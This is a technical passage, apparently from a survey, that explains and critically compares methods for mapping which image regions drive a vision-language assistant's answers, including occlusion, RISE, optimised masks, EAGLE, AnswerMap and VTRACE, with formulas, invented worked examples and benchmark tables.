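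Line-break tokens have no position on the map. Each starts as the same learned vector for every image, but inside the decoder it can attend to the image tokens before it and take in their content. The map can omit line-break tokens as long as the caption gives their share of the total score.

Some researchers avoid tiling. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) used small images and gave InternVL3.5 a single view of each, so every map had 16 by 16 cells. Using a single view for detailed pictures would change the assistant's behaviour as well as the map.

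### Learned queries instead of patches

*LLaVA-UHD v2* (2024) lists two common connectors that do not keep the grid, the Q-Former and the perceiver resampler. BLIP-2, an earlier vision-language assistant, uses a Q-Former with 32 learned vectors called queries. Each query attends to the whole encoded image, and the 32 results become the image tokens. Flamingo's perceiver resampler works similarly with 64 queries. The resulting tokens have no position in the image, so there is nowhere to draw their scores.

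A simple solution is to pass each token's score back along the query's attention. If $s_q$ is the score of token $q$ and $A_{qp}$ is the attention that query $q$ gives to patch $p$, the map is

$$m_p = \sum_q s_q A_{qp}$$

In an invented example with two queries, the first gives 0.7 of its attention to a dog, 0.2 to a sofa and 0.1 to a wall, and the second gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the queries' tokens score 0.8 and 0.2 for the word "dog", the dog region scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. The sofa scores 0.22 and the wall 0.20.

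This map can be wrong even if the token scores are right. If the scores were 0.3 and 0.7 instead, the wall would get 0.45, the dog 0.28 and the sofa 0.27. But if the wall patch is an attention sink with a tiny value vector, nearly all of the second query's content may have come from the sofa and the dog. Real resamplers also have several layers and heads, and a Q-Former's queries exchange information with each other. Multiplying attention matrices through those layers relies on the same assumptions as rollout.

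An alternative is to differentiate the word's logit with respect to each patch vector, through the resampler, and multiply the gradient by the patch vector. The result depends on what the queries retrieved as well as where they attended. The rule by Chefer and colleagues, which weights attention by its gradient, also covers this kind of cross-attention. It outlined objects much better than raw attention or rollout did on DETR, an object detector that also uses learned queries to read an encoded image. That result is evidence that the rule locates objects well, rather than that it faithfully explains the model's output. It also may not carry over to a Q-Former, whose queries need not learn to find individual objects as DETR's do.

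### Why a one-to-one grid is not exact

Even LLaVA-1.5's tidy grid is an approximation, because the encoder mixes information between patches before the decoder receives them. If $e_i$ is image token $i$ and $x_p$ is a pixel, the effect of the pixel on the target $f$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} \cdot \frac{\partial e_i}{\partial x_p}$$

Drawing each token's score on its own patch keeps only the term for the token that covers the pixel. The resulting error is probably small for most tokens, since Luo and colleagues found that ordinary tokens relate mainly to their neighbours. But it can be large for the encoder's sinks, which gather content from across the image.

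Tiling limits this error. InternVL and LLaVA-NeXT encode each tile separately, so a tile token entering the decoder can only hold content from its own tile, though a thumbnail token can hold content from anywhere in the picture. Inside the decoder, image tokens can also attend to earlier image tokens, so maps made from late-layer hidden states reflect further mixing between regions.

Some assistants also pass image content to the decoder in more than one way. Qwen3-VL takes three extra sets of features, called DeepStack features, from the encoder and feeds them in alongside the main image tokens. They match the main tokens one to one, so the grid stays the same. But replacing only the main tokens leaves the extra features in place, and these may still contain information about the object. When Ge and colleagues reused the tokens of a region, they had to select the matching DeepStack features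 too.

Token scores are even harder to trace back to pixels when an assistant has several encoders. Xing and colleagues report that they could not apply T-MM to Cambrian, which combines the features of four encoders, because one of them is a convolutional network with no attention weights to trace. *InternVL-X* (2025) describes Mini-Gemini-HD, in which low-resolution features serve as queries that attend to high-resolution features from a second encoder. A score on one of Mini-Gemini-HD's tokens doesn't show which encoder the evidence came from, or which fine details in the token's region mattered.

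### Smooth maps from coarse grids

Most published overlays look much finer than the grid behind them because plotting code blends neighbouring cells when it enlarges the map. A smooth outline around a dog may come from this blending.

Blending can move the peak. If four tokens in a row score 0, 1, 1 and 0, a common form of cubic interpolation gives 1.125 at the boundary between the two middle tokens, so the brightest point of the overlay is higher than any token's score. When a small object is in the corner of a 28-pixel token, the peak can fall well outside the object, which matters for tests such as the pointing game.

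Coarse grids also limit how closely a map can match an object's outline. For example, a 640 by 640 pixel image might contain a square object 60 pixels wide, with its top-left corner on a corner of the grid. InternVL's 16 by 16 grid has cells 40 pixels wide, and the best choice of whole cells has an intersection over union of 62% with the object. LLaVA-1.5's cells are about 27 pixels wide, and the best choice reaches 79%.

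This may help explain why TAM's maps matched objects in COCO photographs less well on InternVL2.5 than on LLaVA-1.5. The tests in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* used a fixed 448-pixel input for InternVL2.5 and 336 pixels for LLaVA-1.5. But on the GranDf dataset, InternVL2.5 4B scored 22.5% on object overlap, compared with 20.7% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, so grid size can't be the main factor everywhere.

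Real detail finer than a cell requires more measurements. *AnswerMap* cuts the same picture into three bands and then into five. The two sets share no boundaries inside the picture, so together they divide it into seven strips. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions*, get a similar benefit by running the assistant on several sizes of the picture. For assistants with a fixed input size, they paste the smaller versions onto a blank background, so the code must remove the background from each map before averaging the maps. For a single grid, plain square blocks are less attractive than a smooth overlay but show the grid's true resolution.

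### One mask on the input image

Xing and colleagues compute the map directly on the input image, so they don't have to invert the layout of the tokens. They cover the image with a mask of adjustable values and optimise it so that the regions it marks have the largest effect on the answer. They apply the mask before any other processing, so every tile, thumbnail and encoder input comes from the same altered image.

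The optimisation needs gradients from the answer back to the mask, and ordinary image-processing code breaks that chain. LLaVA-OneVision's standard preprocessing resizes and crops with the Pillow and NumPy libraries, which don't keep track of derivatives. Xing and colleagues rewrote these steps as tensor operations that do the same thing and do keep track. If $I_v$ is one of the resulting views, the gradient for mask cell $p$ is then

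$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial M_p} = \sum_v \frac{\partial f}{\partial I_v} \cdot \frac{\partial I_v}{\partial M_p}$$

where $v$ runs over all tiles and the thumbnail. Nobody has to choose between a sum and a maximum, because the chain rule does the combining. It also accounts for padding, overlapping crops and mixing inside the encoder.

The table gives deletion scores (lower is better) and then insertion scores (higher is better) on MMVP. IIA, or iterated integrated attributions, is another gradient method.

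| Method | LLaVA-1.5, one view | LLaVA-OneVision, tiles | Cambrian, four encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 / 0.441 | 0.341 / 0.501 | 0.416 / 0.513 |
| T-MM | 0.778 / 0.418 | 0.528 / 0.589 | – |
| IIA | 0.401 / 0.805 | 0.576 / 0.551 | – |
| Mask on the input | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.305 / 0.778 | 0.375 / 0.657 |

IIA nearly matches the mask on LLaVA-1.5 but falls far behind on the tiled model, as one would expect if tiling were the problem. But Grad-CAM and T-MM do better on the tiled model than on LLaVA-1.5, so tiling can't explain all the differences. The mask also has an advantage because it is optimised for nearly the same quantities that the test measures. The optimisation also penalises rough masks, so the smooth edges of the maps come partly from the method.

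A shared grid on the input image makes it easier to compare assistants. Xing and colleagues found that the regions assistants relied on depended significantly on the vision architecture (p = 0.0008) but not on the size of the language model (p = 0.121). LLaVA-OneVision, which splits the image into tiles, tended to rely on specific details, while Cambrian tended to rely on broader areas.

The mask still requires the assistant's weights and gradients. Methods that only alter pixels and record the output, such as AnswerMap, require neither these nor any knowledge of how the assistant arranges its tokens.

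## Masking the image and watching the answer

The simplest way to test whether a part of the picture matters is to cover it and see what happens to the answer. Occlusion does this with one patch at a time. It keeps the question and the original answer fixed by teacher forcing, moves the patch across the picture, and gives each position $c$ the score

$$s_c = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x \text{ with } c \text{ covered})$$

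where $x$ is the image and question and $y$ is the answer. A large score means that the answer became much less likely.

*DocAttriBench* (2026) uses occlusion to find the part of a document that supplied an answer. Its method, MAPPET, masks one candidate region at a time and measures how far the answer's perplexity rises:

$$\rho = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

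Because perplexity averages over the answer's $N$ tokens, filler words dilute the effect of masking a region. If masking makes one token ten times less likely and leaves the rest unchanged, perplexity rises tenfold for a one-token answer but only 26% for a ten-token answer. This doesn't change the ranking of regions for one answer, but scores can't be compared across answers of different lengths. Occlusion otherwise suits documents well, since an invoice usually gives its due date only once.

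The shape of the patch also matters. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) blacks out a box around each anatomical region. It also tests preset groups of regions, because a prediction may depend on several together. Boxes gave a stronger signal than either masks that followed the region's outline or edits by a generative model. But a box also removes whatever surrounds the region, so the stronger signal doesn't mean that boxes are more accurate.

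### Two dogs in one picture

Occlusion fails when the picture contains the same evidence twice. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, far apart, and an assistant answers "Yes" when someone asks whether there is a dog. These probabilities are invented:

| Dogs left visible | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| both | 0.95 |
| either one | 0.94 |
| neither | 0.05 |

Covering either dog alone lowers the probability by 0.01, no more than covering a piece of wall might by chance. The map is therefore nearly blank, although the answer depends almost entirely on the dogs. A bigger patch helps only if it covers both dogs at once.

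*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that, for a significant number of images, a classifier can reach a confident prediction in several separate ways. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found similar redundancy inside assistants when they replaced image tokens.

RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, gets around the problem by covering many parts at once, in random combinations. It works as follows:

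1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid and keep or drop each cell with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the picture, then crop it at a random offset. This gives a mask $M_i$ with soft edges, whose values run from 0 (black) to 1 (intact).
3. Multiply the picture $I$ by the mask and record the target $f$, such as the probability of the answer.
4. Repeat for $N$ masks, and average them with the recorded targets as weights.

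The score of pixel $\lambda$ is then

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\, \mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. Petsiuk and colleagues use coarse grids because masking pixels independently can cause erratic changes in the output and leaves far too many possible masks to sample.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a simpler reading of the formula. Apart from the soft edges, a pixel's score is the average target over all the masks that keep the pixel. In the example, a mask that keeps the left dog keeps the right one half the time, so the left dog scores (0.95 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.95. The wall doesn't affect the target, so it scores the average over all four combinations, 0.72. Both dogs now score more than 0.2 above the wall. Only differences between scores matter, so the wall's 0.72 means nothing by itself. The linear model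 that Kim and colleagues fitted to random sets of image tokens measures much the same thing.

On ImageNet pictures with the classifier ResNet50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.142 and 0.662 for occlusion with a sliding window. Petsiuk and colleagues also tried RISE on a captioning model that had written "A horse and carriage on a city street". They rescored one word at a time and got separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". Any word can be a target, including one the model didn't write, and they also made a map for "white", which wasn't in the caption.

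The drawback is that this method needs many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for one classifier and 8,000 for another, and some maps were still noisy. An assistant is much slower than those classifiers. In *AnswerMap*, 65 masked pictures took Qwen3-VL 1.8 seconds at 4 billion parameters and 5.9 seconds at 30 billion. At those rates, 8,000 masks would take about 4 minutes and 12 minutes.

### Optimising one mask

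With access to the model's gradients, one can improve a mask step by step instead of sampling thousands. This is how the input mask of Xing and colleagues works. They adapted it from iGOS++, a method for image classifiers. Each cell of the mask $M$ has a value from 0 to 1, and the altered picture blends the original $I$ with a blurred baseline $\tilde I$:

$$\Phi(I, \tilde I, M) = I \odot M + \tilde I \odot (1 - M)$$

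A value of 1 keeps the original pixels, so low values mark the evidence, and the map to draw is $1 - M$. The method looks for the mask that minimises

$$f(\Phi(I, \tilde I, M)) - f(\Phi(I, \tilde I, 1 - M)) + g(M)$$

where $f$ is the summed log-probability of the answer tokens that depend on the image. The first term is small if blurring the marked regions ruins the answer. The second is small if the marked regions alone, on a blurred background, support it.

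The photograph with two dogs shows why both terms are useful. With natural logarithms and nothing marked, the two terms add up to log 0.95 − log 0.05, or 2.94. Marking one dog lowers the sum to 0, because one dog is enough to support the answer. Marking the second dog as well lowers it to −2.94, because blurring the marked regions now removes the evidence. Each dog therefore lowers the sum by 2.94, and both should end up on the map.

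Without the last term, $g$, the method could mark half the picture at no cost:

$$g(M) = \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - M \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 e^{-\gamma t} \lVert 1 - M \rVert_2 + \lambda_3\, \text{BTV}(M)$$

The first part penalises every marked cell, which keeps the map sparse. Bilateral total variation (BTV) penalises rough masks. Xing and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1, $\lambda_2$ to 0.1 and $\lambda_3$ to 10.

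The middle term helps keep the search from stopping at a mask that no small change improves when a very different mask would be much better. The search can stop there because a gradient shows only the effect of a small change. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019), which introduced a forerunner of iGOS++, reduces this risk by replacing the ordinary gradient with integrated gradients, which cover the whole path to a grey or blurred baseline. Xing and colleagues add graduated non-convexity, which starts from an easier problem, closer to a bowl with a single lowest point, and gradually restores the real one. The middle term gives the early problem this bowl shape, and its weight shrinks exponentially with the step number $t$.

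The benefit of this addition is small. On MMVP with LLaVA-1.5, it improved the deletion score from 0.381 to 0.366 and the insertion score from 0.794 to 0.811. On the other two benchmarks, the insertion scores didn't change, and one of the deletion scores got slightly worse. Setting $\lambda_2$ to 1 instead of 0.1 made the MMVP scores much worse than leaving the term out, at 0.514 for deletion and 0.705 for insertion.

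The table extends the earlier comparison on MMVP to three more benchmarks, all with LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-Bench consists of open-ended questions. Each cell gives the deletion score, then the insertion score, on a scale where the blurred image is 0 and the original is 1.

| Method | MMStar | CV-Bench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.689 / 0.372 | 0.651 / 0.587 | 0.685 / 0.379 |
| T-MM | 0.869 / 0.283 | 0.869 / 0.461 | 0.808 / 0.378 |
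| IIA | 0.333 / 0.870 | 0.457 / 0.884 | 0.371 / 0.824 |
| Optimised mask | 0.292 / 0.953 | 0.402 / 0.965 | 0.358 / 0.864 |

The optimised mask has the best score on every test in the table, but two of its competitors did suspiciously badly. Because both tests use the same baseline picture here, reversing T-MM's ranking of regions would give it 0.283 on deletion and 0.869 on insertion for MMStar, close to the optimised mask and slightly better on deletion. A method that ranks regions almost exactly backwards probably has a fault in its adaptation, such as noise from the early layers, which Shen also found in T-MM. IIA is the only close competitor, and the mask's lead over it is modest except on insertion for CV-Bench and MMStar.

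The original iGOS++ optimises two masks, one for deletion and one for insertion, and multiplies them to get the map. Xing and colleagues tested this version too. It scored better in five of six comparisons, but never by more than 0.019, and it took 19.1 seconds per sample instead of 7.4.

### What to put in the gaps

Every method that covers part of a picture has to put something there. Xing and colleagues compared their blurred baseline with a blank picture and with random noise, again on LLaVA-1.5 (deletion, then insertion):

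| Benchmark | Blurred | Noise | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.381 / 0.696 | 0.407 / 0.644 |
| MMStar | 0.292 / 0.953 | 0.295 / 0.838 | 0.317 / 0.805 |
| CV-Bench | 0.402 / 0.965 | 0.392 / 0.884 | 0.403 / 0.837 |

Blur scores clearly higher on insertion, which Xing and colleagues attribute to blurred images staying close to natural ones. But Petsiuk and colleagues had already found that starting from a blurred canvas raises the insertion scores of every method they tried. If the baseline changed in the test as well as in the optimisation, part of the gap comes from an easier test rather than better maps. The deletion scores differ much less, which is consistent with this explanation.

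Filling masked regions with a plain colour can add misleading evidence to the image. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region restored to a plain canvas, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to zero and average fills, which can look like uniform black or grey dots.

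Blur has the opposite fault, because it removes fine detail and leaves coarse information behind. If the question is what colour the wall is, the model can still answer it from a blurred wall, so the map will show the wall as unimportant. Blur is also weak when it covers only a small area, since a good model can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. For this reason Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant fill for deletion and blur for insertion. Grey would be better for a question about colour, and I expect blur to work well for a question about small print.

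### Searching region by region

EAGLE, the method by Chen and colleagues, needs no gradients. It first cuts the picture into superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar colour that tend to follow the edges of objects. It then looks for an order of these regions in which every opening stretch $S$ scores well on

$$F(S) = \sum_{t} p(y_t \mid S) + \sum_{t} \big(1 - p(y_t \mid V \setminus S)\big)$$

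where $V$ is the set of all regions and the sums run over the chosen tokens. The first sum, the insight score, is high if the regions in $S$ are enough for the answer. The second, the necessity score, is high if the answer fails without them.

With 64 regions there are about 18 billion billion possible sets, so EAGLE searches greedily. It tries each region alone and keeps the best one, then tries each remaining region alongside it, and so on until it has ranked them all. The first round takes 64 trials, the next 63, and the total is

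$$64 + 63 + \dots + 1 = \frac{64 \times 65}{2} = 2{,}080$$

Chen and colleagues count these as 2,080 model runs. But each trial uses two pictures, one with only $S$ and one with everything else, so there are about twice as many forward passes. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, logged 4,148 passes for the same greedy search on Qwen2.5-VL 3B.

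In the photograph with two dogs, the left dog alone scores 0.94 + 0.06 = 1.00, and the wall scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Once the left dog is in the set, adding the right dog raises the score to 1.90, while adding the wall leaves it at 1.00. The search therefore ranks both dogs ahead of the wall.

The map's colours are less reliable than the order of its regions. According to the algorithm listing in Chen and colleagues' supplement, the first region gets a value of 0, and each later region gets the previous region's value minus the change in $F$ that it caused. The right dog changes $F$ by 0.90, so its value is −0.90. The wall changes nothing, so it also gets −0.90. The map therefore makes the right dog look as unimportant as the wall, even though the dog ranked second. Insertion and deletion tests wouldn't reveal this problem because they use only the order.

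### What the search buys and costs

Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with LLaVA-CAM and the adapted iGOS++ on one-sentence captions of COCO photographs. They scored each method over all the tokens of each caption.

| Assistant | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Memory (GB) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.530 | 0.532 | 37 | 15 |
| | iGOS++ | 0.529 | 0.517 | 48 | 36 |
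| | EAGLE | 0.597 | 0.455 | 16 | 258 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.561 | 0.546 | 47 | 22 |
| | iGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 | 97 | 63 |
| | EAGLE | 0.701 | 0.460 | 18 | 436 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.612 | 0.624 | 82 | 54 |
| | iGOS++ | 0.627 | 0.573 | 61 | 40 |
| | EAGLE | 0.767 | 0.465 | 12 | 804 |

EAGLE's lead is large, but its objective is almost the same as the test. Summing $F$ over the whole ranking adds each point on the insertion curve to one minus the corresponding point on the deletion curve, so EAGLE searches directly for a good score. The pointing game provides more independent evidence. For object words in captions, the peak of EAGLE's map fell inside the object's box 81% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 78% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, compared with 66% and 67% for iGOS++.

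Computing gradients can take less memory than the reported figures. When Gu and colleagues ran iGOS++ on LLaVA-1.5 with memory-saving settings, chiefly recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, peak memory use fell from 93.9 GB to 18.9 GB. The difference in running time is harder to remove because it comes from the number of passes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search scales poorly compared with lighter methods.

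Using 36 regions instead of 64 reduces the search to 666 trials, about a third as many. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B captions, this lowered the insertion score only from 0.701 to 0.687 and hardly changed the deletion score, but it makes the map coarser.

A greedy search can also go wrong at the start if two regions are useful only together, such as the two halves of a word on a sign. Neither half scores well alone, so the search may pick something else first. Gu and colleagues address this with TRACE, which tests whole sets of regions. For yes/no questions about objects, it draws 32 random sets of ten regions, keeps the best seven, and makes the regions in those sets more likely in the next draw. After five rounds it returns the best set it has tested.

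On Qwen2.5-VL 3B, TRACE took 164 passes, compared with 4,148 for the full greedy search. Its insertion score was only slightly lower (0.891 against 0.931), but its deletion score was much worse (0.685 against 0.371), probably because TRACE rewarded only sufficiency in these experiments. If the picture shows two dogs, for example, a set that contains one of them already gets nearly the top score, and removing that set leaves the other dog in view. TRACE can therefore find some of the evidence for an answer with few passes, but not all of it.

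### Asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* reduces the cost further by asking about large pieces of the picture on their own. It cuts the picture into $K$ horizontal bands and then into $K$ vertical ones, and shows the assistant each band without the rest. With each band comes the question "Is the following present in ANY of these tiles?", followed by the user's query and a request for a yes or no. The method reads the probability of "yes" against "no" from the model's output and doesn't generate any text. The score of the cell where row $i$ meets column $j$ is

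$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

An 8 by 8 map takes 8 + 8 = 16 queries. Occlusion on the same grid takes 65, one for each cell and one for the intact picture. On one A100 GPU, a map took 0.41 seconds with Qwen3-VL 4B and 1.25 seconds with the 30-billion-parameter version. Both times were between four and five times faster than occlusion.

Redundant evidence doesn't hide anything here, because a band that contains one dog gets a confident "yes" whether or not there is another dog elsewhere. But multiplying the scores creates a different problem when two objects match. Suppose one dog is at the top left and another at the bottom right, and every band with a dog in it gets 0.9. The two cells with dogs score 0.81, but so do the empty cells at the top right and bottom left. The answers show which rows and which columns contain a dog, but not which row goes with which column.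 Three dogs in separate rows and columns would produce high scores in nine cells, six of them empty.

The false cells remain even in a finer map. *AnswerMap* can sharpen its result by combining grids of different sizes, stretching each map to the range from 0 to 1 and multiplying them, but the product is still one row profile times one column profile. Very thin bands also leave the model too little to recognise. Agreement with the places the model itself pointed to was best with six bands each way, and there was almost none with 40.

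The method needs only the probabilities of two words, so it also works on closed models whose providers return output probabilities. *AnswerMap* demonstrates this on GPT-6-sol with the query "a truck number 14 on a snow bank". The 8 by 8 map covered two trucks that stood in the same rows. Combining several grids, which took 58 calls, narrowed the map to the correct truck.

### Does a new question explain the old answer?

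Occlusion, RISE, the optimised mask and EAGLE all change the image but keep the original question and answer. *AnswerMap* also changes the question and never uses the answer, so its map is the same whether the assistant calls a red traffic light red or green.

For a query such as "the dog on the sofa", the new question is close to the original, but for other queries the two are less closely related. *AnswerMap* inserts the user's question unchanged, so the assistant may have to judge whether "what number is on the truck?" is present in a strip. If the question is whether the dog is to the left of the lamp, there may be no vertical strip that contains both.

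*AnswerMap* argues that its maps must depend on the image, since the strips differ only in their content and a language prior would affect them all equally. This argument is sound for the map but not for the original answer. An assistant could say that a banana is yellow without using the picture, and the map would still mark the banana. The paper's own results confirm this, since the map's highest value didn't predict whether an answer had needed the image (the area under the ROC curve was 0.49, where 0.5 is chance).

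The map is therefore better described as showing where the assistant recognises what the query mentions. The answer often comes from the same place, and greying out the marked cells did change many answers. But the evidence that an answer depends on those cells comes from greying them out, so anyone who wants to use such a map as an explanation should run that test.

### Choosing a method

The five methods' scores mean different things, so a region can be bright on one map and dark on another without either map being wrong.

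| Method | A high score means | Access | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | the answer suffers when this cell alone disappears | answer probabilities | 65 passes for an 8 by 8 grid |
| RISE | the answer is likelier, on average, when this pixel is visible | answer probabilities | 4,000 to 8,000 passes |
| Optimised mask | the region belongs to a small area that is both sufficient and necessary | weights and gradients | 7.4 seconds on LLaVA-1.5 |
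| EAGLE | the region came early in a search for sufficient and necessary sets | answer probabilities | about 4,160 passes for 64 regions |
| AnswerMap | the row and column through this cell each seem to contain what the query mentions | probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 16 short queries for an 8 by 8 grid |

"Answer probabilities" can be hard to get. Teacher forcing needs the probability of a fixed text under each altered picture, and a service that reports probabilities only for the words its model has just generated can't supply that for a long answer. One way around this is to ask for a one-word answer and track its first token, as Gu and colleagues do. Occlusion then needs 65 calls to the service per map, which is manageable, but EAGLE's search would need more than 4,000.

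## Image evidence that passes through written reasoning

Masking with teacher forcing can miss image evidence that reaches a word through earlier words, and so can maps of direct links. This matters most when an assistant reasons in writing before it answers. Suppose it writes "The man wears a peaked cap with a badge" and concludes "so he is a police officer". Both kinds of map for "officer" may look empty, even though the assistant based its answer on the cap.

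Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, measured how early in its reasoning an assistant can do without the image. They gave the 72-billion-parameter reasoning model QVQ mathematical questions that it couldn't answer without the image, then interrupted it, removed the image and let it finish from its own text. The model scored 43.1 with the image present throughout and 40.9 when they removed it halfway, while removing it early lowered the score by about 20%. By the midpoint, the model had apparently written down most of the visual information it needed.

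In *Visual Thoughts*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare such written descriptions to a computer's cache, because the model uses them in later steps instead of the image. When they had Qwen2-VL 7B describe the image before reasoning, its average score over nine tasks rose from 56.1 to 59.8.

The same problem affects text-only models. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP to trace Qwen3 8B's answers back to a long document. The model's reasoning received about 80% of the credit, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%.

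### Adding up every path

Yuan and colleagues published the VTRACE method in September 2026. It first measures the direct link between every pair of tokens, then adds up all the chains of links from an image token to the answer.

For a link from token $i$ to a later token $j$, let $f_i^{\ell,h}$ be the vector that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ retrieves from $i$, after the head's output matrix. VTRACE subtracts the average of these vectors over all image tokens if $i$ is an image token, or over all prompt-text tokens if it is a word of the prompt. If two patches supply (5, 1) and (5, −1), for example, only (0, 1) and (0, −1) remain. This removes whatever every patch contributes alike. With $\tilde f$ for the result and $\Delta_j^\ell$ for everything that the layer's attention adds at position $j$, the link is

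$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\Big[\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{\ell,h}\, \tilde f_i^{\ell,h} \cdot \Delta_j^\ell\Big]^+}{\lVert \Delta_j^\ell \rVert}$$

A link is strong if $j$ attends to $i$ and the retrieved vector points the same way as the total update. As in T-MM, negative contributions count as zero.

VTRACE then divides all links by the largest one to get $\hat W$. The matrix power $\hat W^2$ contains the total weight of all two-link paths, $\hat W^3$ that of all three-link paths, and so on. With a path weight $g$, the sum over all paths is

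$$R = g\hat W + g^2 \hat W^2 + g^3 \hat W^3 + \dots = (I - g\hat W)^{-1} - I$$

Links only run forwards, so a path among $T$ tokens has at most $T-1$ links. The series is therefore finite, and the formula is exact for any $g$.

An invented chain has three tokens, which are a patch showing the cap, the written word "badge" and the answer "officer". The link from patch to "badge" is 1, from "badge" to "officer" 0.5, and from patch to "officer" 0.02. With $g = 1$,

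$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0.02 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0.52 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cap patch's total influence on "officer" is 0.52, which is 0.02 directly plus 1 × 0.5 through "badge". A patch of blank wall with a direct link of 0.05 and no other links would rank above the cap patch by direct links but far below it by total influence.

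To score a token $r$ for a set of target positions $\mathcal{A}$, VTRACE multiplies what the token receives by what it passes on:

$$u_r = \Big(1 + \sum_{i<r} R_{ir}\Big) \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} R_{rj}$$

Here the patch scores 0.52 and "badge" scores (1 + 1) × 0.5 = 1. Half of the score for "badge" comes from the patch, so these scores overlap and their sum isn't meaningful. A last step rescales image scores against text scores without changing the ranking of the patches.

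In a real case from Yuan and colleagues, evidence from an officer's cap reached the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". The relevant patch ranked 164th of 176 when scored by direct links, 51st by the strongest single path, and 2nd by all paths together.

The image's share of the answer's credit also rose as longer paths were counted, from 0.7% for direct links alone to 1.6% with paths of up to two links, 6.2% with up to eight and 8.5% with all paths.

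But the size of these shares depends partly on how the links are scaled. Suppose 300 tokens lie between a patch and the answer, and every link has a weight of 0.01. The direct link contributes 0.01, and all paths together contribute 0.01 × 1.01³⁰⁰, or about 0.20. If every link has a weight of 0.02, the total is about 7.6. Since VTRACE divides by the largest link, one unusually strong link anywhere in the sequence weakens all the indirect paths. Tuning $g$ can correct for this on average. The best value was 1 for VTRACE, but about 0.5 when Yuan and colleagues added the path sum to IFR, an earlier method that traces contributions through a model's components.

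Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, had already used the same sum for text models, with a different scaling. They scale the links into each written word to sum to one, so the input tokens' total scores for that word also sum to one. This avoids the explosive growth and lets each score be read as a share. They acknowledge that the sum treats influence as linear and drops negative contributions, so it simplifies the model's computation.

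### Results on six benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on Qwen3-VL 8B. They had the model reason and answer once per question, then blurred or restored image patches in the order ranked by each method's map. The table gives deletion scores (lower is better), then insertion scores (higher is better). The last column gives the best score on each test among IFR, AttnLRP, attention rollout and two others.

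| Benchmark | VTRACE | FlashTrace | FlowTracer | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.352 / 0.600 | 0.394 / 0.555 | 0.412 / 0.532 | 0.384 / 0.563 |
| MathVista | 0.311 / 0.662 | 0.354 / 0.600 | 0.368 / 0.579 | 0.358 / 0.599 |
| MMMU | 0.379 / 0.665 | 0.417 / 0.618 | 0.438 / 0.595 | 0.419 / 0.627 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.378 / 0.645 | 0.429 / 0.583 | 0.442 / 0.570 | 0.413 / 0.604 |
| MathVerse | 0.296 / 0.684 | 0.341 / 0.644 | 0.341 / 0.636 | 0.345 / 0.640 |
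| VisualPuzzles | 0.309 / 0.557 | 0.358 / 0.510 | 0.379 / 0.468 | 0.324 / 0.531 |

VTRACE has the best scores throughout the table, by moderate margins. It also won most comparisons on other models, though attention rollout had a slightly better insertion score for VisualPuzzles on InternVL3.5 8B (0.622 against 0.617). Most of the advantage comes from the path sum. Without it, the average insertion score fell from 0.631 to 0.578 and the deletion score worsened from 0.327 to 0.362. Removing the subtraction of averages had a smaller effect, with scores of 0.625 and 0.340.

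These tests don't check the claim about the cap, because they score the probability of the whole fixed response, and the final answer is only a few of its words. Words such as "cap" and "badge" depend directly on the picture, so a map can score well by highlighting the regions that the response describes. A more direct test would blur the cap, have the assistant reason again from the start, and see whether the answer changed.

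The method also depends on what the assistant wrote. For a question about which snooker ball was closest to a player, VTRACE marked the balls but also the player and the edge of the table. Yuan and colleagues suggest that VTRACE can miss important regions when the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect them.

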